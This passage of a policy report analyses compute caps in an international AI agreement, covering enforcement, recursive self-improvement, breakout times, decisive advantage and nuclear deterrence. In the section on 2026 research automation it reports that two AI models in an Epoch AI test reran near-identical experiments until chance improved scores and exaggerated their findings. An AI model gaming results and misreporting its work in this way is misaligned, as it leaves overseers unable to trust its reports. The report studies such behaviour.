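Better hardware raises the number of FLOP per day that a given budget buys but leaves the FLOP requirement unchanged. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assumed that chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a factor of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for better algorithms, which multiply to a bit more than a 10-fold annual increase in what developers can do. A cap would presumably stop most of the growth in investment. At 1.5 times per year, hardware alone would improve 3.4-fold over three years, so a defector in the worked example that had replaced its old chips at the same cost would need 38 days instead of 128.

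A limit in H100-equivalents blocks the upgrade to newer chips, but a limit on the number of chips does not. Newer chips help a hidden site in either case, because it needs fewer machines and less electricity for the same work. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so every year without a cap also leaves a much larger stock for a later agreement to control.

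Limits on cluster size rest on the assumption that a large training run needs a large cluster, which is becoming less true. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two alternatives. In one, a large company links data centres in different places, and developers have already trained several frontier models this way. In the other, many participants pool their chips over the internet without central control. The main obstacle is communication, because chips that train a model together have to exchange updates constantly. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer between exchanges, but make training somewhat less efficient. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a government could split a large run among many smaller data centres and easily tolerate the lost efficiency. Inspectors would then have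 to watch the smaller sites too.

Epoch AI found that by late 2025 the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold at the frontier, but Epoch considered it unlikely that their organisers would gather enough chips to catch up this decade. A network could break a strict cap without matching the frontier, however. The largest active one was running at about 9 × 10^17 operations a second, which would take it past 10^24 FLOP in 13 days. Volunteers could therefore already exceed a limit as low as MIRI's if governments let them keep their chips outside monitored sites.

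### From training models to running them

Developers devote a growing share of their chips to running models (inference). Kumar and Manning assumed that 40% of AI compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that, with the rest going to inference and experiments. A defector that moved all its chips to training would then have 2.5 times its usual training compute at the 40% share and 3.3 times at the 30% share. The more AI a country uses in peacetime, the more chips it could switch to training.

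Inference also weakens training limits more directly, because a model can do better on hard problems when it runs for longer. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, improved as much as they would have with 10 times the pre-training compute. These models also used chips much more heavily for each answer. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*. A ceiling on training FLOP does not cover inference. Barnett argues that inspectors might have to monitor inference as well if running a permitted model for longer could make it dangerously capable. Monitoring would be easier if reaching that level required a large cluster, since large clusters would already be under inspection.

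### MIRI's thresholds and their margin

The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and places no conditions on those below 10^22. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals, notes that the draft also has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training of an existing model.

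The draft's limit on unmonitored clusters fits these numbers fairly well. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilization would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. An owner could therefore reach the monitored range within weeks, but could hardly complete a prohibited run on one such cluster.

The main drawback of a low limit is that it rules out models like those people already use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit, according to Scher and colleagues. The benefit is a margin against algorithmic progress. If training a dangerous system takes 10^28 FLOP today, that requirement has to fall 10,000-fold before a run within the limit could produce one. This would take about 9 years if the requirement halved every 8 months, 27 years if it halved every 24 months, and 4 years if it fell 10-fold a year. If a dangerous system takes 10^26 FLOP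 today, the same three rates give roughly 4, 13 and 2 years. After that, a member could build a dangerous system without breaking the limit, unless the treaty's technical body had lowered it.

Other proposals leave less room between the limit and the compute a breakout needs. Koopmanschap and Barten list one that would prohibit runs above 10^25 FLOP and two that set the limit at 10^27. If a breakout needs 10^28 FLOP today and that amount halves every 8 months, as assumed above, it would fall to 10^27 in a little over two years. The two proposals with the 10^27 limit also cap processing speed, one at 10^19 operations a second and the other at 10^20. At 10^20 operations a second, about what 100,000 H100s can do at full use, reaching 10^28 FLOP takes more than three years, and at 10^19 it takes about 32. The speed cap helps only if the defector cannot link more chips on the day it breaks out.

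### Enforcement as thresholds drop

As algorithms improve, members would have to lower their thresholds, and inspectors would have to control smaller and smaller amounts of hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory asked which part of enforcement would fail first. They divided enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of chips at monitored sites, making sure new chips go to those sites, and finding hidden chips. For each task, they looked for a breaking point, the threshold below which the available methods stop working.

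They expect the first two tasks to remain feasible as thresholds fall, though at a rising cost. Inspectors monitor each chip at a declared site individually, so the number of chips a violation takes matters little. Inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. New chips come from a handful of factories, which members could track or, in the worst case, shut down.

Finding hidden chips is the task that fails as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection fails below about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner makes no effort to hide the site. If the owner does try to hide it, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

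The figure of 10,000 rests on one analysis of satellite images from open sources, and intelligence agencies may well do better. The study also leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, consumer graphics chips, and what happens after somebody finds a violation. Its ranking of the three tasks seems more reliable than the figure of 10,000.

A hidden site that is harmless today could become dangerous as algorithms improve. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, a defector would need roughly 79 years to reach 10^28 FLOP. If the compute requirement halved every 8 months, the same site would need about three and a half years if it started after three years of progress, and 57 days if it started after six. Members might respond by searching harder for chips, but they could not restore the old requirement. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and thinks limits on compute would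 probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

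## How automated AI research shortens a breakout

The estimates of algorithmic progress in the worked example measure progress from research done almost entirely by people. If AI systems take over that research, the compute a breakout needs could fall much faster, and faster still as the systems improve. This feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that such a loop would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

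### The feedback loop

Suppose a developer trains a model that can do every part of AI research, from choosing a question to running the experiments and interpreting them. When training ends, the developer uses the same chips to run copies of the model as researchers. The copies find more efficient algorithms. The chips can then run more copies, or the developer can train a more capable model and run that instead. The larger or better workforce finds further improvements, and the cycle repeats. The cycle needs no new chips, so a limit on the stock of chips does not stop it.

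Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, analyze this loop. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a cluster that can train a frontier model can then run many copies. They estimated that the number was probably hundreds of thousands in early 2025 and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. The first copies might be slow researchers. If a copy must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts. Better efficiency would then reduce the thinking time needed. Eth and Davidson thought efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that it might double every month or two once AI did all the research.

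### The condition for acceleration

Each gain in efficiency enlarges the workforce, but the next gain is harder to find, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Eth and Davidson express this as a ratio, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. They count a new capability as the efficiency gain that would help research by the same amount. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

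Their illustration begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months, and the same chips can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the third takes four and a half papers, four researchers need about five weeks. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, but physical limits would eventually slow it down.

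The general rule follows from the definition of r. To double efficiency, total research effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The effort each new doubling takes grows by the same factor, while the workforce doubles:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes a month and that the number of chips stays fixed. Eth and Davidson give the sequences for 0.7 and 3, and the other figures follow from the same rule.

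| r | First five doublings, in days | Time for a 32-fold gain | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 30, 24, 19, 15, 12 | 3.3 months | 4.4 months |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

The calculation assumes that ten researchers achieve as much in one month as one researcher does in ten months. Real teams duplicate some of their work, and allowing for this would move every row closer to the row for r = 1.

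Even when r is 0.7 and progress is slowing, software improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to a year of AI progress at the 2025 pace, including gains from additional chips. If governments froze the world's chip supply on the day AI could automate research, AI might still advance for another year at about the 2025 pace, starting from systems that were already very capable.

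### Would it happen, and how far would it go?

Nobody can yet measure r for research done entirely by AI, so Eth and Davidson infer it from human research. For image recognition, they use an Epoch AI analysis that compared efficiency gains with growth in the number of people publishing in the field. Its central estimate of r is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other areas run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

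These figures leave out improvements made after the main training run and most of the value of new capabilities. Eth and Davidson think each omission could mean the true r is up to twice as high, which brings their estimate to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because a fixed stock of chips would hold back experiments. This range includes both accelerating and slowing progress, and they put the chance of acceleration at 30% to 60%. The evidence is quite indirect. For example, the image recognition figure concerns the compute needed to train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one.

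*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a probability of about 60% that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year. It puts the chance of compressing more than ten years into one at about 20%. These estimates depend on how much full automation speeds up research at first, on r, and on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

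Davidson estimated the limit partly by asking people how far efficiency could improve beyond the human brain's. In comments on the paper, critics objected that important inputs were guesses by five employees of AI companies. Davidson agreed that the limit was much more uncertain than the model allowed, and that very large explosions should therefore be given a higher probability.

The brain does suggest that training methods could be far more efficient. By a common but very rough estimate, it performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over the 30 years from birth to productive adulthood. The largest known training run used about 500 times as many. The MIRI draft's limit on training runs is also 10^24 operations. If AI researchers found algorithms that learn as efficiently as people do, a run within that limit might produce a system as capable as a person.

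### Experiments need chips

The main objection to a software explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. Software improved quickly in years when the supply of chips was also growing quickly, so larger and more numerous experiments may explain some of the improvement. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results, and they would also need some of those chips to run on.

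Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. Automated researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment begins, stop it once the answer is clear, or work on improvements that need little compute, such as better tools and instructions for existing models. Small experiments can also help predict how large models will behave. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

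That last example is weaker than it looks, because predicting how one design will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding out which of many new designs will work best there. Eth and Davidson acknowledged that easy improvements might run out if hardware stopped growing, and called for research on whether growing compute had made advances such as the Transformer possible. Later that year, Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, which supports the sceptics' view. This is a reason to expect r in the lower part of the 0.5 to 2 range, though it does not rule out a value above 1.

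Training time also slows a breakout. A frontier run can take months, and if every generation of AI researchers has to wait for the next model, a doubling cannot take a few days. But developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, the total never exceeds 20 months, however many runs there are. At 75%, it never exceeds eight months. Davidson estimated that waiting for training would make the time from full automation to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long. If so, rivals would gain between zero and several extra months.

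### How much research AI did in 2026

By late 2026, AI was doing much of the work at the leading developers, but there was less agreement about whether this had sped up progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference.

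Partial automation speeds up research by a limited amount because people still have to do the rest. If agents did 46% of all research instantly and people did the other 54% at their usual speed, research would go less than twice as fast. With 90% automated, it could go ten times as fast, and with 95%, twenty times. Much of the speedup would therefore come from automating the last few kinds of task.

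In a small randomized experiment by METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster using one of two Anthropic models (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is a large gain from a change of model, but the task had a single goal that was easy to measure.

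AI did much worse when it had to find something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a better way to give a model further training. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% for equal training time. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

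Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups exaggerated what they had found. People would have to check such work closely, which takes up much of the time automation is supposed to save. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still fell short of it, so models had trouble carrying out a good idea too. Owen and Bye stress, though, that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have done.

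*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a different test with a similar result. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors graded the work and rejected both results. Two papers and one training method are a small sample, but they suggest that AI was further from automating whole research projects than its success on short tasks implies.

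Accounts from inside the companies conflict. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company also said its Gemini 4 Argon model had not reached its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated a roughly 30% chance that it would report crossing one by late 2027. But The News International reported that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on November 29, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The October report is stronger evidence because it included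 measurements, though the company's situation may have changed since.

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gave earlier forecasts for when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers. All its authors now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. The main evidence for the change is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

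Outsiders have trouble checking claims of this kind. METR had unusual access when preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Researchers at both organisations were also uncertain how to interpret what they had seen. Inspectors under a cap would need at least as much access and would be asking for it on behalf of rival governments.

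### The distance between the cap and automation

If progress speeds up sharply once AI can do all AI research, a cap just below that point leaves much less breakout time than a cap far below it. Suppose a member gains a decisive lead when its software is 32 times as good as it was at full automation. Suppose also that until full automation, software doubles in quality every three months, Eth and Davidson's rough estimate of the 2025 pace. After that, the first doubling takes a month and later ones follow the rule above. The table gives the breakout time for caps one doubling and seven doublings below full automation.

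| Progress after automation | Cap one doubling below | Cap seven doublings below |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 18 months | 36 months |
| r = 0.7 | 13 months | 31 months |
| r = 1 | 8 months | 26 months |
| r = 1.5 | 6.3 months | 24 months |
| r = 3 | 5.4 months | 23 months |

At r = 3, automation shortens both breakout times by 12.6 months, which is more than two thirds of the total under the high cap and about a third under the low one. If the response takes five months, inspectors have about 12 days to detect a breach of the high cap and 18 months to detect a breach of the low one.

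The example probably makes the high cap look safer than it would be. AI systems one doubling short of full automation would already do most of the research, so that doubling would take less than three months. Members could also use such systems for research without breaking a limit on training runs, since running a model is not training. Algorithms would then improve quickly even though every member complied, and the compute needed to reach full automation would fall towards the cap.

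Under a low cap, a defector with enough chips can cover the distance to automation with a larger training run instead of better software. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would complete a run seven doublings larger, or 128 times the cap, in about 37 days. A low cap on training therefore gives the long breakout times in the table only if members also have few chips available for a breach, or if the distance to automation is much greater than 128-fold.

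Negotiators would also have to know where the point of automation is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow. A cap that rises on a schedule, as in Plan A, could reach that point before anyone recognises it. A cap agreed after full automation could not keep members below that point, because they would already have the weights of models that can do the research. In the example, breakout would then take between 2.4 and 10 months, depending on r. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, governments have little time to agree on a cap that avoids this.

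### Why a covert project may miss the acceleration

A covert project has few chips, and it needs them to train the first automated researcher, run copies of it and test their ideas. In the simple model behind the tables, a tenth of the chips do a tenth of the research, so every doubling takes ten times as long. Suppose a million H100-equivalents can complete the first doubling in a month. At r = 3, they achieve a 32-fold gain in 2.4 months. A hidden site with 100,000 would need two years, and one with 10,000 would need 20 years. The real slowdown is probably smaller, because a small group of researchers duplicates less work, but it could still lengthen a breakout from months to years.

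A defector might get around this by stealing the weights of a capable model and so avoiding the first training run. It could also spread copies of the model over many small sites, because copies doing research do not have to exchange data constantly, as chips in a training run do. Or it could run permitted models on declared chips and disguise the research as ordinary commercial use.

The most dangerous plan may combine secret research with an open breakout. A member could secretly use permitted models to look for better algorithms and start a forbidden training run only after finding them. In the earlier worked example, a million H100-equivalents would need 9.5 months to reach 10^28 FLOP. If secret research had made training 32 times as efficient, the same chips would need nine days for an equivalent run. Inspectors who watched only for large training runs would see no sign of the breach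 until that run began.

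## How large a lead must be to be decisive

A 32-fold gain in software after full automation is a convenient end point for calculating breakout time, but nobody knows whether it would let one country dominate another.

Most discussions of the end point start from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage". He meant a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the idea to I. J. Good's earlier concept of an intelligence explosion, which the science fiction author Vernor Vinge popularized in the 1990s. In early versions, a single AI project made a sudden jump and left everyone else behind. Many people thought such a jump unrealistic. In response, Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic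 advantage* (2019) used historical analogies to argue that gradual progress could produce the same result.

A rival's lead can be decisive for members of a cap agreement even if it falls far short of giving the rival world domination. It is decisive if it leaves them unable to protect their vital interests, even if the rival never uses it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, however, Bostrom thinks many of the reasons for human restraint would not apply to an AI system.

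### Four end points for one breach

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP. One member openly breaks it with a million H100-equivalents, its rivals stay at the cap, and a response takes five months.

The defector passes its rivals' frozen frontier in three days. Breakout takes 9.5 months if the end point is a specific capability, such as doing all AI research or breaking into almost any network, and that capability takes 10^28 FLOP. To disarm a nuclear rival, the defector would also have to build sensors, missiles and interceptors, and the table includes an assumed five more years for this. To outgrow its rivals economically, it might need ten years after reaching the capability, based on a RAND model described below.

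| End point | Breakout time | Response window |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the rivals' frozen frontier | 3 days | none |
| Reaching a named capability first | 9.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Being able to disarm a nuclear rival | 5.8 years | 5.4 years |
| Outgrowing rivals economically | 10.8 years | 10.4 years |

The first end point is probably too early. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones in May 2026, but China could still protect its vital interests. A named capability is a more practical end point because inspectors can test for it, but it is decisive only if the leader can turn it into power before others acquire it.

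Rivals could lose the ability to respond long before the breakout ends, even in the last two windows, which look comfortable. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, modelled a leader and a follower whose AI quality, use of AI and computing hardware affect one another. In this model, a lead becomes decisive when it reinforces itself, so that the follower can no longer restore the balance. Sytsma's newsletter summary of the same name reports that between 40% and 60% of 4,000 simulations ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's and the gap still growing. Where better AI sped up AI progress, the median time to that point was about ten years and the shortest was about three.

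Sytsma then let the follower try to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware once the income gap reached fivefold. These efforts prevented the 100-fold gap in over 90% of the cases driven by investment and hardware, but in only 12% of those driven by an intelligence explosion. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, and it measures income rather than military power, so the dates are not forecasts. But the result is a good reason to measure breakout time only up to the point where others can no longer stop the leader, which may come years before the leader is visibly dominant.

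### Why a lead of months could be enough

The value of a lead in months depends on how fast AI is improving. If software doubles in quality every three months, a developer with a six-month lead has software four times as good as its rival's. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes its software 64 times as good.

The leader could also deploy a very large workforce at once. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked US senators what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1% of human ones. Mitre's example of a resulting "wonder weapon" was a system extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

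Cyber operations are the most plausible way to turn a short lead into power, because software needs no factory. An early version of the necessary AI already exists. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government could have used it against American infrastructure, and that governments can put such capabilities into use within weeks. It thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors, and in the Firefox example defenders benefited first.

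A short lead could also grow if the leader used it to hold others back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect countries to sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatens to give that rival sole dominance. A leader could also sabotage its pursuers, and would have better tools. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, on the forum LessWrong, added that a country further into an intelligence explosion would be much harder to hack. If so, the leader could damage its rivals' training runs while protecting its own, and a lead of a few months might become permanent. This works only if rivals limit themselves to cyberattacks, since a government that expects to lose could still bomb data centres or threaten nuclear war.

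### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. Even a rival with far better AI would then risk its own cities if it invaded the country or tried to overthrow its government. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to remove a second strike: destroying all the weapons at once, disabling the systems that leaders use to order a launch, and shooting down the missiles.

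An attacker trying to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons would have to find submarines across tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and the submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and could search images for the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. Defenders can respond cheaply with decoys, recordings of submarine noise and netting over roads, most of which do not need advanced AI.

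The attacker would also need near-perfect results. If it has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt is independent, its chance of destroying all of them is only 37%. Raising that to 99% would take a 99.99% chance against each launcher. Real failures would not be independent, because one flaw in the sensors could hide many launchers. The attacker could not rehearse the whole attack to find such flaws. Missing a single submarine could leave the defender with as many as 200 warheads.

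The other two methods have similar problems. Missile defences have less than 30 minutes to tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, which travel at 20 times the speed of sound. Hackers might delay an order to retaliate, and Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems. But governments protect these systems heavily and plan for their loss. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered them to retaliate if the country has been destroyed.

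The political scientist James Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He adds that a country that no longer trusted its missiles could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's territory.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) argues that cost, rather than physics, has made a disarming strike impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing investment. If AI does most of the engineering and paperwork, and the interceptor costs $100,000, the advantage shifts to the defender. A country leading in AI might then afford radar and laser satellites that track submarines, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.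 Pimpale thinks this could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s.

But these projects would take years and rivals would see many of them, so they support a breakout time of years rather than months. A sudden improvement in how a country analyses the intelligence it already collects would be faster, and Winter-Levy notes that rivals might not detect it. The US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, though never good enough for a disarming strike. A country could briefly gain a similar advantage if AI improved faster than its rivals could adapt. Even then, a president would have to risk whole cities on an AI system's untested assessment that it had found every weapon.

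A lead of months is therefore unlikely to be enough to disarm a major nuclear power. But the protection a nuclear arsenal gives has limits. Some strategists think destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons is worthwhile even if the rest survive, because losing two cities is much less bad than losing 20. Nuclear threats are also credible only in defence of vital interests, so they might not stop the leading country from taking over markets or sabotaging a rival's AI project. A much smaller lead could be decisive against a member of the cap that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally.

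### Factories and institutions

Most military advantages need more than a good design. Fearon points out in Kreps et al. that a brilliant plan for drone swarms still needs factories and production lines, and thousands of decisions about how the armed forces will use the drones. AI could speed up the planning, but people and organisations with conflicting interests would still have to agree.

Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig believes that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), makes a similar point. Winter-Levy adds that even if a breakthrough came overnight, testing it and updating military doctrine and bureaucracy would generally take much longer.

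Pruet and colleagues also describe how far science could outpace military planning. If AI sped up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, it would bring a century of progress by 2040, before the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed. This is a thought experiment, and they stress that few measurements of AI's effect on science exist. Even if the discoveries came that quickly, someone would still have to build the sensors and put them in the ocean.

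Institutions therefore probably add years to any breakout that has to end in new hardware, but much less time to one that ends in a cyberattack. They can also delay the other side's response, since a government that takes years to adopt a new weapon may take months to agree on sanctions.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain a decisive lead without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that AI and robots could turn economic output into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger. The paper illustrates this with a simple equation, where Y₀ is initial output, t is time and k sets the speed:

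Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Suppose one bloc starts with 60 units of output and another with 40, and k is 1/1,200. After 10 years they have 120 and 60. After 15 years they have 240 and 80, and after 19 years 1,200 and 109. The larger bloc's share has risen from 60% to 92%, although both follow the same rule. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

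If everyone else can trade with one another, a country needs more than half of world output for this to work. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought suggests that a comparable rise could take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

Copying is the main obstacle to a leader outgrowing the rest of the world. Other countries can take apart the leader's robots, train their own models on the outputs of its better ones, or steal its model weights. American AI companies would also want to sell services to foreign factories, which would spread the technology further. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop the spread.

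Theft could also shorten a lead in AI itself. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks leading companies are far from able to keep out skilled state hackers, so other countries will stay close behind, limited mainly by their computing power. The LessWrong commenter replied that spying and leaks happen at human speed. A thief who needs three months to steal and use a method is behind by a factor of two if software doubles every three months, and by a factor of eight if it doubles every month. Copying therefore helps least during a fast breakout, the kind rivals fear most.

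Economic size may not bring control either. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, but can do little to make its government give up anything it considers vital.

### When governments believe a short lead is decisive

A government has to decide what to do about a breach before anyone knows which end point is right. In the example above, a government that worries only about being disarmed can spend years on inspections and sanctions. A government that thinks the first country to automate AI research will win has to detect a hidden breach within four and a half months, and it may act on weak evidence because better evidence could come too late.

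*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on how the US government might respond to human-level AI. Participants who thought such AI would give the first country to build it a major advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercises show what participants advised, not what a president would do.

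Pruet and colleagues illustrate the incentive to attack first with two countries, one of them permanently behind in AI. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the weaker country loses more by attacking than by waiting. But if a small lead could suddenly become decisive, attacking first may seem less harmful than waiting. A country that is confident it has time to respond is therefore less likely to attack, even if it turns out to be wrong.

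Official language already favours the more alarming view. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest, and says the administration's policies lay the groundwork for American AI dominance. A rival could easily conclude that US officials think a lead of months would be decisive, though the paper does not show that they do. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage for the first country would drive an all-out race.

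The members of a cap may disagree about the end point, and the shortest estimate may matter most. If Washington thinks breakout takes six years and Beijing thinks it takes nine months, Beijing has reason to break the cap first or to attack at the first sign of cheating. Washington would then also have to plan for nine months, even if its own estimate was correct.

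## How a breach is detected and answered

Whichever end point rivals fear, detecting and answering a breach takes four stages. Somebody notices a sign of cheating, inspectors or intelligence agencies confirm it, leaders decide what to do, and the measures they choose take effect. The first two stages make up the detection delay, and the last two make up the response delay. Better monitoring mainly shortens the detection delay, which is why Iklé asked in 1961 what would happen after detection.

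The durations in this table are invented, but they show how differently the stages can add up.

| Stage | Open breakout | Covert breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 day | 8 months |
| Confirming | none | 3 months |
| Deciding | 1 month | 3 months |
| Acting | 4 months | 4 months |
| Total | 5 months | 18 months |

The covert breach takes more than three times as long to answer. It could still be the less dangerous of the two, because a hidden project has far fewer chips and may need many years to gain a decisive lead.

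### When the breach is open

When a member breaks out openly, its rivals can restart their own programmes or try to stop the defector's.

Restarting can keep the defector's lead small, though it does not stop the breakout. Suppose two countries each have a million H100-equivalents, and training a dangerous system takes 10^28 FLOP, or 9.5 months on that many chips. If the second country restarts two months after the first breaks out, it finishes two months after the first. The cap has failed, but the defector's lead is decisive only if two months is enough. If the second country has half as many chips, it finishes 11.5 months after the first, and restarting may not protect it.

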